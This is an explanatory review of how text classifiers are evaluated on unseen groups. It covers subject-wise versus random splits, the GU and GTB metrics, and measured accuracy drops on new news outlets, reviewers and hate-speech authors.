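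Karim and Hossain then compared the two kinds of folds on three national health surveys, covering chronic pain, diabetes, and suicidal thoughts among high-school students. Members of the same cluster were barely alike, with shares of 0.02 to 0.04, and the AUC never differed by more than 0.004 between the two kinds of folds. Random folds would have been good enough for those surveys. Movie reviews are probably a harder case, because many name characters or actors and so identify the movie.

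A split that doesn't match the intended use can even be the better choice, because it sometimes adds only a little bias and makes the estimate much less noisy (Vehtari, 2020, *Cross-validation FAQ*). With five news outlets, for example, the result of a test on unseen outlets depends heavily on which outlets are in the data. But a developer needs some reason to believe the bias is small, such as a check like Karim and Hossain's.

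### The dispute over patients

Saeb and colleagues argued that a test should match how the tool will be used. Doctors need a diagnostic tool for people whose condition they don't yet know, so the tool will have no earlier labeled records of those people. Record-wise splits make the tool look more accurate than it will be because, unlike subject-wise splits, they don't reproduce this situation.

Two reviewers of the article, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, published their views with a reply from its authors in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Little accepted that classifiers can identify people instead of disease, but argued that subject-wise splits don't solve the problem and can create new ones.

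The theory behind ordinary cross-validation assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Little described a model in which each record is drawn independently, by picking a person at random and then picking one of that person's records. If you divide such records at random, both parts have the same distribution, but this isn't true if you divide them by person, because people differ. Little supported this with voice recordings from people with Parkinson's. For the feature examined, each person's values had a different distribution from everyone else's, and there was almost no correlation between successive recordings of one person.

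The objection depends on which population the records come from. If it is everyone who might need a diagnosis, independent draws would almost never produce many records from the same few people. The assumption of independent draws fits such a dataset only if those few people are the whole population of interest. A record-wise split then correctly estimates accuracy on further records from them, but the tool is for other people. Those people will differ from the ones in the training data, so the test should reproduce that difference.

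In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) simulated Little's model with 20 people. Each person's records varied independently around that person's typical level, and the disease had no effect on them. The classifier still reached an AUC of 0.89 under a record-wise split, so the score can be misleading even when the records vary independently.

Little argued that holding out people can weaken the classifier. If only one person shows a certain pattern and that person is in the test set, no classifier could learn the pattern from the training data. The gap in scores between a random split and a split by person might then come from underfitting, meaning that the classifier has learned too little, rather than from memorizing people.

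This is partly true. In the activity data, the error on unseen people fell from 27% with two people in the study to 9% with thirty, using two folds in both cases. A developer who tests a classifier trained on part of the data, and then trains the final version on all of it, may underestimate how well the final version performs. The effect should be small when there are hundreds of movies and large when there are five outlets. But errors on patterns missing from the training data are still real errors, because new patients will also show such patterns.

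Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, later tested whether underfitting could explain the gap. They assigned each person a random diagnosis, the same for all of that person's records, and then trained and tested a classifier under a record-wise split. Because the diagnoses were unrelated to disease, an AUC consistently above 0.5 could only come from recognizing people.

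With voice recordings from 22 people, random diagnoses typically gave an AUC of around 0.95, and the real diagnoses did no better, so the classifier was mostly identifying voices. With phone-screen tapping data from the same number of people, the real diagnoses gave a higher AUC than nearly all the random ones, so that classifier had also learned something about the disease. In both cases, the AUC for random diagnoses fell as the number of people grew, presumably because it is harder to tell hundreds of people apart than 22.

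Chaibub Neto and colleagues did find signs of underfitting under subject-wise splits, and they expected that adding participants would reduce it. But they concluded that underfitting alone could not explain the gap. The 0.95 supports their conclusion, because a classifier can't reach it by learning more about the disease when the diagnoses are random.

Little argued that the problem is the confound, here the link between a person's identity and the diagnosis, and that researchers should remove it at its source. Changing the split doesn't remove it, and researchers may trust a result merely because they used the recommended split, even if another confound, such as age, remains.

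Varoquaux agreed that a different split can measure the effect of a confound but not remove it. This is a good reason to do more than change the split, but it doesn't justify going back to random splits. For example, a developer of a review classifier could replace the names of characters and actors before training, but would still have to test on unseen movies to find out whether that worked. Little suggested trying both splits and looking for a confound if the results differ unexpectedly.

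Varoquaux also described the choice of split mathematically, using Z for the person a record belongs to. If a tool has to work for new people, the error to estimate is an average over possible values of Z, and all of a person's records should be on one side of the split. If the tool predicts the future of a patient whose history it knows, the error is conditional on Z, and the patient should appear on both sides. Whether identity counts as a confound therefore depends on which of these uses is being tested.

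In their reply, Saeb and colleagues still advised subject-wise splits for diagnosis. They wrote that with a small enough group and a record-wise split, one could diagnose Parkinson's from nose length. They accepted that subject-wise splits give a correct estimate only if the participants are a random sample of the people who will use the tool and the developers don't tune it on the test data. They also granted that a record-wise split does no harm if the classifier can't pick up the differences between people, but said they had never seen such a case in years of work with biomedical data.

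Saeb and colleagues make the stronger argument about diagnosis, because Little's main objection assumes that future records will come from the same people as the training data. But Little is right that a subject-wise split does not fix the classifier, and that a score from only a few people is unreliable.

### Choosing a split for a review site

A site that will classify reviews of new movies should hold out whole movies. The result estimates accuracy on other movies like those in the dataset. If next year's releases will differ from the older movies in the dataset, the site can hold out the most recent movies instead of a random selection.

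A site that keeps receiving reviews of movies already in its catalog should have each movie in both training and test data. In the worked example, with base rates of 90% and 10%, the movie-only classifier would be 90% accurate for such a site. Testing on unseen movies would show 50% accuracy and lead the site to reject a classifier that scores as well as any other on the site's reviews.

Even here, a random split is not quite right, because it lets the classifier learn from later reviews and then tests it on earlier ones, which can't happen in use. Saeb and colleagues raised this problem for patients whose history is known. The site should train on reviews up to a certain date and test on later reviews of the same movies. If opinion of a film has changed in the meantime, this test will show the loss of accuracy that a random split would mostly hide.

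Many sites receive reviews of both known and new movies. They can measure accuracy separately for each kind and weight each figure by its share of future reviews. If 80% of future reviews are about known movies, the classifier with both cues in the worked example would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%, and the movie-only classifier would score 82%. A random split would have given both classifiers 90%.

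The site also has to decide whether accuracy is the right measure. If the goal is to find the few people who disliked a popular film, the movie-only classifier is useless because it labels every review of that film positive, as does the most accurate classifier that uses both cues. In every hundred reviews, the wording-only classifier finds 7.5 of the 10 negative ones but also wrongly flags 22.5 positive ones.

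## How was accuracy on unseen groups made into a measure of generic knowledge?

Bouvier and colleagues measured generic knowledge by dividing a classifier's accuracy on unseen groups by its accuracy on new examples from familiar groups. They called this ratio generalization onto unknown (GU). In their experiments with product reviews, GU was always close to 100%. This is weaker evidence of generic knowledge than it seems, because they had balanced the labels within every product, so learning which products people liked could not improve the classifier's accuracy.

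### The definition of GU

The definition starts with a group-disjoint split, in which S′ is the set of products used for training and S* the set used for testing. In the product-review experiment, each set had 25 products. Two further conditions fix how often each product occurs and how its labels are distributed:

P(S = s) = 1/|S′| in training,  P*(S = s) = 1/|S*| in testing,

P(Y | S) = P*(Y | S) = P(Y).

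P describes the training data, P* describes the test data, and |S′| is the number of products in S′.

The first condition gives every product the same weight, however many reviews it has. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on a test product with 900 reviews and 60% accurate on another with 100. Its accuracy over all 1,000 reviews is 87%, but it is 75% when the two products are weighted equally.

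The second condition makes the label independent of the product. If half of all reviews are positive, half the reviews of each product must be positive, in both training and test data.

The last step is the division:

GU = 100 × (accuracy on unseen products) / (accuracy on held-out reviews of the training products).

Dividing makes it easier to compare datasets of different difficulty. A classifier whose accuracy drops from 90% on familiar products to 88.2% on unseen ones has a GU of 98%, and so does one that drops from 70% to 68.6%. GU can exceed 100% if the unseen products are easier than the familiar ones.

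### Generalization under target bias

The companion metric, generalization under target bias (GTB), uses the same products in training and testing but changes how often their reviews are positive. Bouvier and colleagues give the example of a bank that used to grant loans more readily to men. A classifier trained on the bank's records may learn to favor men, and it will then be less accurate on test data where men and women receive loans equally often.

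To create such a bias in reviews, they give each product s a favored label, y_s. The parameter β is the share of the product's training reviews that have this label:

P_β(Y = y_s | S = s) = β.

Any other labels share the remaining 1 − β equally. With two labels, β = 0.5 means no link between product and label, and β = 1 means that all training reviews of a product have the same label. Bouvier and colleagues took products two at a time and chose at random which would be mostly positive and which mostly negative. GTB is accuracy on test data in which label and product are independent, as a percentage of accuracy on test data with the same bias as the training data.

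Only the mix of labels changes between training and testing. The products stay equally common, and people write positive and negative reviews of each product in the same way. A classifier that ignores the product should therefore have a GTB near 100%, while one that relies on a product's reputation will lose accuracy. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) had used this design in computer vision, with a bias closely tied to the label in training and almost unrelated to it in testing.

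### Two older measures

Bouvier and colleagues compared their metrics with two that other researchers already used, discrimination and identifiability.

The discrimination measure comes from research on fairness. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) defines it as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the desirable label. In the paper's example of ten job applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women were accepted, so the discrimination is 80% − 40% = 40%. The same formula works for a classifier's predictions.

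Because fifty products give no single pair of groups to compare, Bouvier and colleagues put all products whose most common label is y on one side and the rest on the other. Discrimination for y is the difference between the two sides in how often the classifier predicts y. A perfect classifier has some discrimination if the data are biased. With β = 0.9, it correctly labels 90% of the reviews positive on one side and 10% on the other, so its discrimination is 0.8. In general, its discrimination is 2β − 1, so they also reported discrimination divided by 2β − 1, which gives a perfect classifier a score of 1. They could not use discrimination alongside GU, because no product has a most common label when the labels are balanced.

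Identifiability measures how much a classifier's internal representation of a text reveals about the group. Researchers train a probe, a second small classifier, to predict S from the representation, and report its accuracy. The rationale is that a model can't favor a group it can't recognize. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, trained representations to keep as much information as possible about a person except membership in a protected group. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017) pursued a similar goal by training two networks against each other, one to build the representation and the other to identify the unwanted attribute from it. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019) reports the accuracy of such predictions alongside accuracy on the task itself.

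### Filtering the reviews

Some reviews reveal more about the product than others. "Great, would buy again" could be about almost anything, but a review that names a book's heroine could hardly be about another book. Bouvier and colleagues wanted to see what happens as the text becomes more revealing, so they discarded the least revealing reviews:

1. Divide the reviews into ten batches.
2. For each batch, train a classifier on the other nine to guess the product from the text.
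3. Score each review in the batch by how much its text narrows down the product.
4. Discard the reviews with the lowest scores, taking equal numbers of positive and negative ones from each product.
5. Repeat the procedure on the reviews that remain.

The score in step 3 is

i(x) = H(S) − H(S | X = x),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With fifty equally common products and natural logarithms, H(S) is log 50, or about 3.91. A review that could be about any of them leaves the uncertainty at 3.91 and scores 0. A review that leaves two products equally likely reduces the uncertainty to log 2, about 0.69, and scores 3.22. The average score over all reviews is the *mutual information* between text and product. The method tends to underestimate it, because a better guesser might find clues that this one missed.

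Step 4 keeps the labels balanced, so filtering makes the product easier to recognize but no more useful for predicting the label. Bouvier and colleagues filtered twice, setting the cutoff at the lowest quarter of scores in the first round and the lowest third of the remaining scores in the second.

### The experiment

They used Amazon reviews of books, electronics and music, plus Yelp reviews. Ratings of one to three stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. From each dataset they took the fifty products with the most reviews, then discarded reviews until each product had equal numbers of positive and negative ones. The formal definition would require every product to have the same number of reviews, but the paper doesn't mention ensuring this.

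The classifier was fastText, a fast and simple method published in 2016. It represents each word and each pair of neighboring words by a list of numbers (here twenty) that it learns during training. It averages these lists over the text and predicts the label from the average.

For each dataset, Bouvier and colleagues randomly split the fifty products into 25 for training and 25 for testing. They did this fifty times and averaged the results so that the outcome would not depend on a single split. The table shows the data and the average GU before and after two rounds of filtering.

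| Dataset | Reviews | Mutual information | GU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 103,000 → 48,000 | 1.68 → 2.86 | 99.4% → 99.0% |
| Amazon books | 142,000 → 68,000 | 1.22 → 2.60 | 98.3% → 97.2% |
| Amazon electronics | 129,000 → 71,000 | 2.62 → 3.34 | 98.8% → 98.2% |
| Amazon music | 101,000 → 48,000 | 2.20 → 3.15 | 98.7% → 96.9% |

The standard deviation across the fifty divisions was 0.5 to 0.9 points before filtering and 1.0 to 1.4 points after two rounds of filtering. Bouvier and colleagues concluded that the classifier was robust to new products and that GU falls as the text reveals more about the product.

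The fall is small but occurs in all four datasets. Its cause is less certain, because filtering also removed about half the reviews, and a classifier with less training data may rely more on incidental features of the products in that data. Removing the same number of reviews at random would have shown whether the smaller training set explained the fall, but the paper reports no such comparison.

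The same classifier looked worse on GTB, which the paper reports only in graphs. GTB fell both as β rose and as filtering proceeded. Bouvier and colleagues preferred it because both changes should make the task harder. They warn in their abstract that product identity may "badly" affect a simple classifier, and this warning must be based on GTB, since GU barely changed.

Discrimination was harder to interpret. It rises automatically with β. After division by 2β − 1, it rose with filtering but fell with β, which they found counterintuitive. Part of that fall may be arithmetic, because discrimination can't exceed 1, which limits the divided figure to 5 at β = 0.6 and 1 at β = 1. The divided figure also mixes bias with ordinary mistakes. A classifier that ignores the product and is right 90% of the time gets 0.8, and some reliance on the product would raise that figure toward the "perfect" value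 of 1.

### What the probes missed

In the GTB experiment, the probe's accuracy at identifying the product was less than 2% above that of always guessing the most common product. Yet the classifier's predictions depended on the product, since GTB fell. Bouvier and colleagues concluded that a representation can look invariant while the model is not. They were therefore skeptical of adversarial methods, which train a model until a second network can no longer identify the group. They acknowledged, however, that they had studied only one case.

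Their result may have a simple explanation. A biased classifier doesn't need to encode which of fifty products a review is about, only whether that product's training reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative. Suppose its representation revealed only that. With fifty equally common products, a blind guess at the product would be right 2% of the time, and a probe that could rule out half of them would be right 4% of the time. So even a completely biased classifier would raise the probe's accuracy by only two percentage points. A probe that predicted the product's more common training label instead of its identity might well have exposed the bias.

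For GU, the probe had the easier task of telling whether a review came from a training product or an unseen one. Before filtering, its accuracy was 52% to 57%, against roughly 50% for guessing. Yelp had the most identifiable products and also the highest GU, although one would expect a classifier to do worse on products that are easier to distinguish from the training ones. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but the result agrees with the paper's view that identifiability is a poor guide to accuracy on new products.

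Later experiments support both sides of the argument about hiding the group. Ragonesi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, found that the models whose representations shared the least information with the biased attribute also did best on unbiased data. They used this to choose settings when they had no unbiased validation data. But Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Domain Adaptation*, describe a case where hiding the source of an example does harm. Their photographs of office objects came from three sources, including Amazon and a webcam, and they trained on labeled images from one source and unlabeled images from another. An adversarial method raised average accuracy on the second source from 76% to 82%. When they made half of the object types five times as common in the labeled images, the same method scored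 68%, while the network without it scored 78%. If the sources differ in how common each label is, forcing their representations to match can pair images of different objects.

### What balanced labels hide

The two-cue classifier from the movie example scored 90% on familiar movies and 75% on new ones, a GU of 83%. If half the reviews of every movie had been positive, a movie's reputation wouldn't have helped predict the labels in training. The classifier would have learned to use only the wording, scoring 75% on both kinds of movie, for a GU of 100%. But the same learning method would still rely on reputations if trained on ordinary reviews. A GU near 100% on balanced data therefore can't show that a classifier would ignore reputations when they help predict the labels.

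Bouvier and colleagues balanced the labels to keep GU from measuring the same thing as GTB. This is a sensible way to separate two effects. GU tests new products after training without any link between product and label, while GTB tests familiar products after training with such a link. Neither metric covers the common situation of a review site, where a classifier is usually trained on products with lopsided ratings and then applied to new products. An ordinary group-disjoint split that leaves each group's base rate alone, as in the *Large Movie Review Dataset*, does cover it.

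GU can still detect another kind of group knowledge. If buyers of one laptop keep complaining about its hinge, the classifier may learn that "hinge" is a negative word, even though half the laptop's reviews are positive. It will then tend to misjudge reviews that praise another laptop's hinge, which lowers GU. GU also falls if reviews of new products express opinions in words that the classifier never saw in training.

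Using fastText limits how much of this could appear. Because the method averages its word representations, each word or word pair pushes the prediction in a fixed direction, whatever else the text contains. It can learn that "hinge" is bad, but not that it is bad in reviews of one laptop and good in reviews of another, unless a neighboring word distinguishes the two. A transformer can learn such combinations, so it has more ways to learn group knowledge. Pretraining also usually gives it broad knowledge of language, which could help it with new products. The 2019 figures don't show which effect would be larger, and they are a poor basis for predicting the GU of a current model.

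### What the ratio hides

GU measures how much of its accuracy a classifier keeps on new groups, so a classifier that has learned little can still have a high GU. One that guesses at random gets 50% on both familiar and new products, which gives it a GU of 100%. One that gets 95% on familiar products and 90% on new ones is far more useful, but its GU is only about 95%. Anyone who reports GU should therefore report both accuracies too. Bouvier and colleagues report only GU, so readers can't tell how accurate their classifier was on either kind of product.

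The ratio also makes losses look small. With two balanced labels, a classifier that is 90% accurate on familiar products and no better than chance on new ones still has a GU of 56%. At the lowest GU in the table, 96.9%, a classifier that is 90% accurate on familiar products would be 87.2% accurate on new ones. Its error rate would rise from 10% to 12.8%, an increase of more than a quarter. Subtracting the 50% that guessing would achieve from both accuracies before dividing gives a stricter figure, 93% in this case.

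The meaning of a high GU also depends on how much the unseen groups differ from the training groups. In each of the Amazon experiments, the training and test products came from the same category and were all among its fifty most reviewed. A classifier could have a high GU because it learned how people write about popular books, and still do badly on reviews of obscure books or kitchen appliances. It could also have learned shortcuts that work for every product in the data. So "generic" in the paper's sense means only that the knowledge carries over from 25 products to 25 similar ones.

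### Did the metric catch on?

Other researchers do not seem to have adopted GU by name. DBLP, a bibliography, lists the 2019 paper by Bouvier and colleagues only as a preprint. *Controlled Representation Learning* (Bouvier, Hudelot and colleagues, 2019), a poster on Bouvier's doctoral research, presents the work as a filtering strategy and a general method for introducing bias into datasets, and names neither metric. In *Robust Domain Adaptation*, Bouvier and colleagues reported plain accuracy on the new source of images.

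Testing on unseen groups is common under other names, such as cross-domain evaluation and domain generalization. In that work, the groups are usually broader than single products, such as whole categories of goods, and researchers usually report accuracy or F1 on the new domain rather than a ratio.

Test groups may also resemble the training groups. Seegmiller, Gatto and Preum (2024) argue that cross-domain tests only assume that the two domains differ, and so can hide failures on texts very unlike the training texts. They propose adding a metric called Depth F1 to existing ones to account for how similar the test texts are to the training texts. A similar check would have been useful in the 2019 experiment, where an average over 25 popular books could hide poor results on the few least like the training books.

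## How much does accuracy fall on new authors, reviewers and news outlets?

Text classifiers have lost between 0 and 43 percentage points of accuracy when tested on new groups instead of familiar ones. This drop, the *split gap*, is the score under a random split minus the score under a group-disjoint split. It was largest for news, where nearly all of an outlet's articles have the same label, and smallest for reviews and posts by thousands of different people. Most of the measurements were made in 2019 and 2020 on models of that time.

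### News outlets

Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, trained classifiers to label political news articles as left, center or right. They collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets through AllSides, a website that rates the leaning of individual articles. Only 1,080 articles (3.1%) had a different label from their outlet. A classifier could therefore be right about 97% of the time by identifying each article's outlet and predicting that outlet's label.

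Baly and colleagues deleted the names of authors and outlets from the texts to make both harder to recognize. They built two training sets and used the same test set for both, with 100 articles from each of 12 outlets. For the group-disjoint split, they discarded the other 5,470 articles from those outlets, trained on 46 different outlets and used 15 more for validation. For the random split, they kept the 5,470 articles and randomly divided everything outside the test set between training and validation.

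| Classifier | Test outlets also in training | Test outlets new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.8% | 36.8% |
| LSTM | 66.2% | 32.3% |

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, learns from a large body of general text before it sees any labeled articles. The LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. On new outlets, both were less accurate than giving every article the test set's most common label, which would have scored 41.7%. Choosing among the three labels at random would have scored about 33%.

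Both columns come from the same 1,200 articles, so harder articles from the new outlets can't explain the 43-point fall. The random split provided more training articles (26,828 instead of 22,969), but the difference is too small to account for it.

Recognizing the outlet could explain BERT's entire score on articles from familiar outlets. In a separate experiment, Baly and colleagues trained BERT to identify which outlet had published an article. It was right 80% of the time, although the most common outlet accounted for only 10% of the articles. A classifier that identified outlets this well and gave each article its outlet's usual label, which is correct for 97% of articles, would label about 78% of all articles correctly (0.80 × 0.97). Lucky guesses on the rest would raise its accuracy to roughly 84%, which is higher than BERT's.

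BERT did better than the LSTM on familiar outlets but lost more on new ones, 43 points compared with 34. Baly and colleagues cite earlier work on propaganda by Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, who also found that more powerful models lost more on unseen sources. A stronger model may therefore do better under a random split partly because it memorizes sources better.

The score of 36.8% is only a rough estimate of accuracy on new outlets. Each of the 12 test outlets accounts for 8.3% of the test articles, so misjudging one more outlet's leaning would lower the score by about eight points. Baly and colleagues also trained each model only once. But a fall of 43 points is equivalent to misclassifying every article from more than five of the 12 outlets, which is hard to attribute to an unlucky choice of outlets.

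### Training a classifier to ignore the outlet

Baly and colleagues tried two ways to stop BERT from relying on the outlet. One was adversarial training, in which a second network predicts the outlet from BERT's internal representation of the article. Bouvier and colleagues had been skeptical of such methods, but this one raised accuracy on new outlets from 36.8% to 46.2%. That is only a little above the 41.7% from always choosing the most common label.

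The more successful method trained BERT on articles in threes. Each triplet has an anchor article, a "positive" article with the same leaning from a different outlet, and a "negative" article with a different leaning from the anchor's own outlet. BERT represents each article as a list of numbers, and training reduces

loss = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0).

D is the distance between two lists, and a, p and n are the lists for the anchor, the positive and the negative. The loss is zero when the positive is at least ε closer to the anchor than the negative is. A model that grouped articles by outlet would have a high loss, because it would place the negative near the anchor. After training with this loss, BERT learned the labels in the usual way and scored 51.4% on new outlets.

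The method depends heavily on a few unusual articles. Each triplet includes two articles from the same outlet with different leanings, so at least one of them must depart from the outlet's usual label. The dataset has only 1,080 such exceptions, and Baly and colleagues used 35,017 triplets, so each exception must have appeared in more than thirty triplets on average. A dataset that gave every article its outlet's label would have no such triplets to train on.

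BERT's mistakes also became less serious after training on triplets. Baly and colleagues report mean absolute error, which counts confusing left with right as twice as large a mistake as confusing either with center. Combined with the accuracies, it implies that BERT confused left with right in about 27% of articles from new outlets before this training and about 2% after.

### Describing an outlet by its audience

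Baly and colleagues then added information about the new outlets themselves. For each outlet, they collected the profile descriptions of up to 1,000 of its followers on Twitter (now X) and averaged them into one numerical summary. A classifier that used only this summary reached 62.7% accuracy on new outlets. Adding ordinary BERT's representation of the articles raised accuracy only to 63.1%, while adding the representation learned from triplets raised it to 72.0%. A classifier that used only Wikipedia pages about the outlets reached 41.9%.

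The followers' profiles are information about a group, but not group knowledge, because a news aggregator could collect them for an outlet it had never seen without labeling any of its articles. But the profiles are the same for every article in an outlet, so on their own they can't identify the occasional conservative column in a liberal newspaper.

### Reviewers on Amazon and Yelp

Some people give five stars more readily than others, so recognizing who wrote a review might help a classifier predict its rating. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. In one of them, Amazon-WILDS, a classifier uses a review's text to predict its rating, from one to five stars. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 reviewers.

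Koh and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100,050 reviews by 1,334 new reviewers. They also tested it on further reviews by 626 of the training reviewers, which serves the same purpose as a random split. Accuracy was 74.7% for familiar reviewers and 71.9% for new ones, a fall of 2.8 percentage points.

The 10th percentile of accuracy per reviewer also fell, from 57.3% for familiar reviewers to 53.8% for new ones. A tenth of reviewers get accuracy below this level. A company may care about this figure because a good average can hide people for whom the classifier works badly.

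Accuracy differed much more between individual reviewers than between familiar and new reviewers as groups. Among new reviewers, it ranged from 12% to 100%. Each had only 75 test reviews, so luck would cause some variation, but Koh and colleagues calculated that luck alone would have put the 10th percentile of accuracy at 65.4%. They suggest that accuracy may vary partly because some people write reviews that reveal little about the rating they gave.

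Koh and colleagues tried three training methods designed to work across groups, and all three scored lower on new reviewers than ordinary training did, at 70.0% to 71.1%. But in the news data, both methods for ignoring the outlet improved accuracy. The results probably differ because BERT's predictions about news depended heavily on the outlet, whereas the reviewer's identity had little effect on predictions about reviews, so suppressing it could not help much.

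A similar test on Yelp showed no fall. Koh and colleagues trained BERT on about a million reviews by 11,856 people, and it scored 70.9% for familiar reviewers and 71.5% for new ones. The 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers was 56.0% for both groups. They had chosen their ten main datasets for their large drops, so they put this result in an appendix on datasets without performance drops. A reader who saw only the main ten would overestimate how much accuracy a typical classifier loses on new groups.

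### Reading a new reviewer's other reviews

A classifier can also use information about a reviewer who wasn't in its training data. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave the classifier 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings, alongside the review to be rated, because the way people write may indicate how they rate. The classifier learned how to use these extra reviews from the training reviewers, then did the same for new reviewers.

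When the model was given 20 reviews by each new reviewer as context, average accuracy on Amazon-WILDS rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. Both gains are modest, and the first is about as large as the margin of ±1.1 points that Zhu and colleagues give for the average without context. The method requires all 20 reviews, which a site won't have when someone posts their first.

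Zhu and colleagues also prove when such information must help. Suppose "works fine" most often means five stars from a generous reviewer and four from a strict one. A classifier given only those two words must predict the same rating for both reviewers, so it will predict the less likely rating for at least one of them.

Let ε be the probability that two reviewers who might have written the same text call for different best answers. Let γ be the smallest lead in probability that the best answer ever has over the runner-up. Then knowing about the reviewer lowers the best achievable error rate by at least

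γ · ε / 2.

The ε / 2 arises because a single answer can match at most one of two different best answers, so a text-only classifier misses the best answer at least half as often as reviewers disagree. Each miss raises the chance of error by at least γ. If reviewers disagreed on 20% of texts and the best answer were always 0.3 more probable than any other, knowing the reviewer would lower the error rate by at least three percentage points. If the best answer for each text were the same for every reviewer, knowing the reviewer could not improve on the best text-only classifier.

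This gain is a legitimate one, since it comes from evidence about the new reviewer and a test on unseen reviewers confirms it.

### Hate speech by three prolific users

Researchers have often trained hate speech classifiers on about 17,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, each labeled racist, sexist or neither. In *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, Klubička and Fernández (2018) could still download 5,068 of the hateful tweets, and found that three users had written 83% of them. One user had written 1,927, all labeled racist, and the other two had written 1,320 and 964, labeled sexist.

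Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) calculated in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* that a program could reach an F1 of 87% by recognizing only two users. It would label all tweets by one of them racist, all tweets by the other sexist, and everything else harmless.

Arango and colleagues then re-evaluated two published neural networks that had reported F1 scores above 90%. Both original evaluations had other leaks. One team had used the test tweets and their labels to learn numerical representations of words. The other had duplicated hateful tweets before splitting the data, so identical tweets appeared in both the training and test sets. Arango and colleagues reproduced the original results, fixed these errors, and finally kept each user's tweets together in either the training or the test set. The table shows macro-F1, the average F1 over labels.

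| Evaluation | Model by Badjatiya and colleagues | Model by Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Other leaks fixed, random split | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| Users kept separate | 43.9% | 34.9% |

With users kept separate, the two models found only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets.

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from a task with only two labels, hateful or not, which should if anything have made classification easier. More importantly, Arango and colleagues kept at least 85% of the tweets with each label in training. By Klubička and Fernández's counts, each of the three prolific users had written more than 15% of the hateful tweets, so all three must have been in training every time. The models had to learn to recognize hate speech mainly from three people's tweets, then find it in tweets by hundreds of others. Some of the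 fall may therefore come from training on too narrow a set of examples, the underfitting that Little described in medical data, and not only from memorizing users.

Differences in subject matter may contribute too. Klubička and Fernández found that about 14% of the sexist tweets mentioned *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) notes that "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with hateful tweets in the same collection. If particular users wrote about particular subjects, holding out the users also held out their subjects, so the test can't separate the two effects.

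### One model on three collections of tweets

Chaudhry and Lease (2020) made a cleaner comparison in *You Are What You Tweet*. They trained one type of model on three collections and tested it under both splits, with the same labels each time.

| Collection | Split by tweet | Split by user | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 80.3% | 61.1% | 19.2 |
| Mixed collection by Arango and colleagues | 82.0% | 75.7% | 6.3 |
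| Davidson and colleagues | 69.9% | 68.8% | 1.1 |

By 2020, only six of the racist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy collection were still available, so the classifier only had to separate sexist tweets from the rest. Losing the racist tweets also removed the most extreme author from the data, but macro-F1 still fell by 19 points on new authors.

Authorship is much less concentrated in the collection by Davidson and colleagues. Chaudhry and Lease found 1,118 of its hateful tweets, by 566 users, or about two each, so a model can learn little about any one user. The F1 for hate speech was 34% when the data was split by tweet and 31% when it was split by user. However, the model was poor at finding hate speech under either split, so its score had little room to fall on new users.

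Arango and colleagues built the mixed collection to reduce the influence of prolific users. They kept at most 250 tweets per user for each label and added the hateful tweets from the Davidson collection. Their two models then reached macro-F1 scores of 78.4% and 75.8% on new users. These scores probably overstate the improvement. Nearly half of the hateful tweets, and none of the harmless ones, came from the Davidson collection, so a model could label a tweet hateful because it resembled tweets from that collection.

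Arango and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing the models on separate data, 9,000 tweets from a 2019 competition. After training on the original Waseem and Hovy collection, both models had an F1 of about 21% for hateful tweets. After training on the mixed collection, which is half the size, they reached 53% and 62%. The wider range of authors may have helped, but the added tweets also brought new subjects and kinds of hate speech.

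Chaudhry and Lease also tried giving the model up to 20 recent tweets by each author, much as Zhu and colleagues later did with reviews. On the Waseem and Hovy collection, this raised macro-F1 by 7.3 points when they split the data by tweet but only 2.5 points when they split it by user. The extra tweets may have mostly helped the model recognize authors who were also in its training data. Testing only on a random split by tweet would have greatly overestimated the benefit for new users.

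### Anxiety posts by tens of thousands of authors

*Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) found that F1 dropped by only about 0.7 points on new authors. Its classifier, which separates posts in Reddit's anxiety forums from posts in general ones, had an F1 of about 90% under a random split and 89.3% when no author appeared in both the training and test data.

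The study used 143,497 anxiety posts by 86,880 people, an average of 1.7 posts each. An author with one post can't be in both the training and test sets, so a random split already tests the classifier on many new authors.

The classifier was also too simple to learn much about individuals. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and it used only 13, such as the length of a post, the positivity of its wording and the share of words like "I" and "my". Thousands of people have similar values on all of these. A large language model trained on the full text of the same posts could pick up names, places and turns of phrase, so its accuracy might fall more on new authors.

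The posts from general forums, which make up half of the data, lacked consistent author identifiers, so it is unclear how well the split separated their authors. Any remaining overlap would raise the author-disjoint score and make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Purchase records that repeat

*Spend Classification Without Leakage*, the 2026 study of purchase records, found that about 61% of test rows under a random split had the same item text as a training row. A classifier can label those rows by repeating the labels it saw in training.

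The overlap limits how large the split gap can be but doesn't determine it. If a classifier gets a share R of the repeated rows right and a share N of the others, its accuracy under a random split is 0.61R + 0.39N. If new texts are equally difficult under both splits, its accuracy on a group-disjoint split is about N, and the gap is

0.61 × (R − N).

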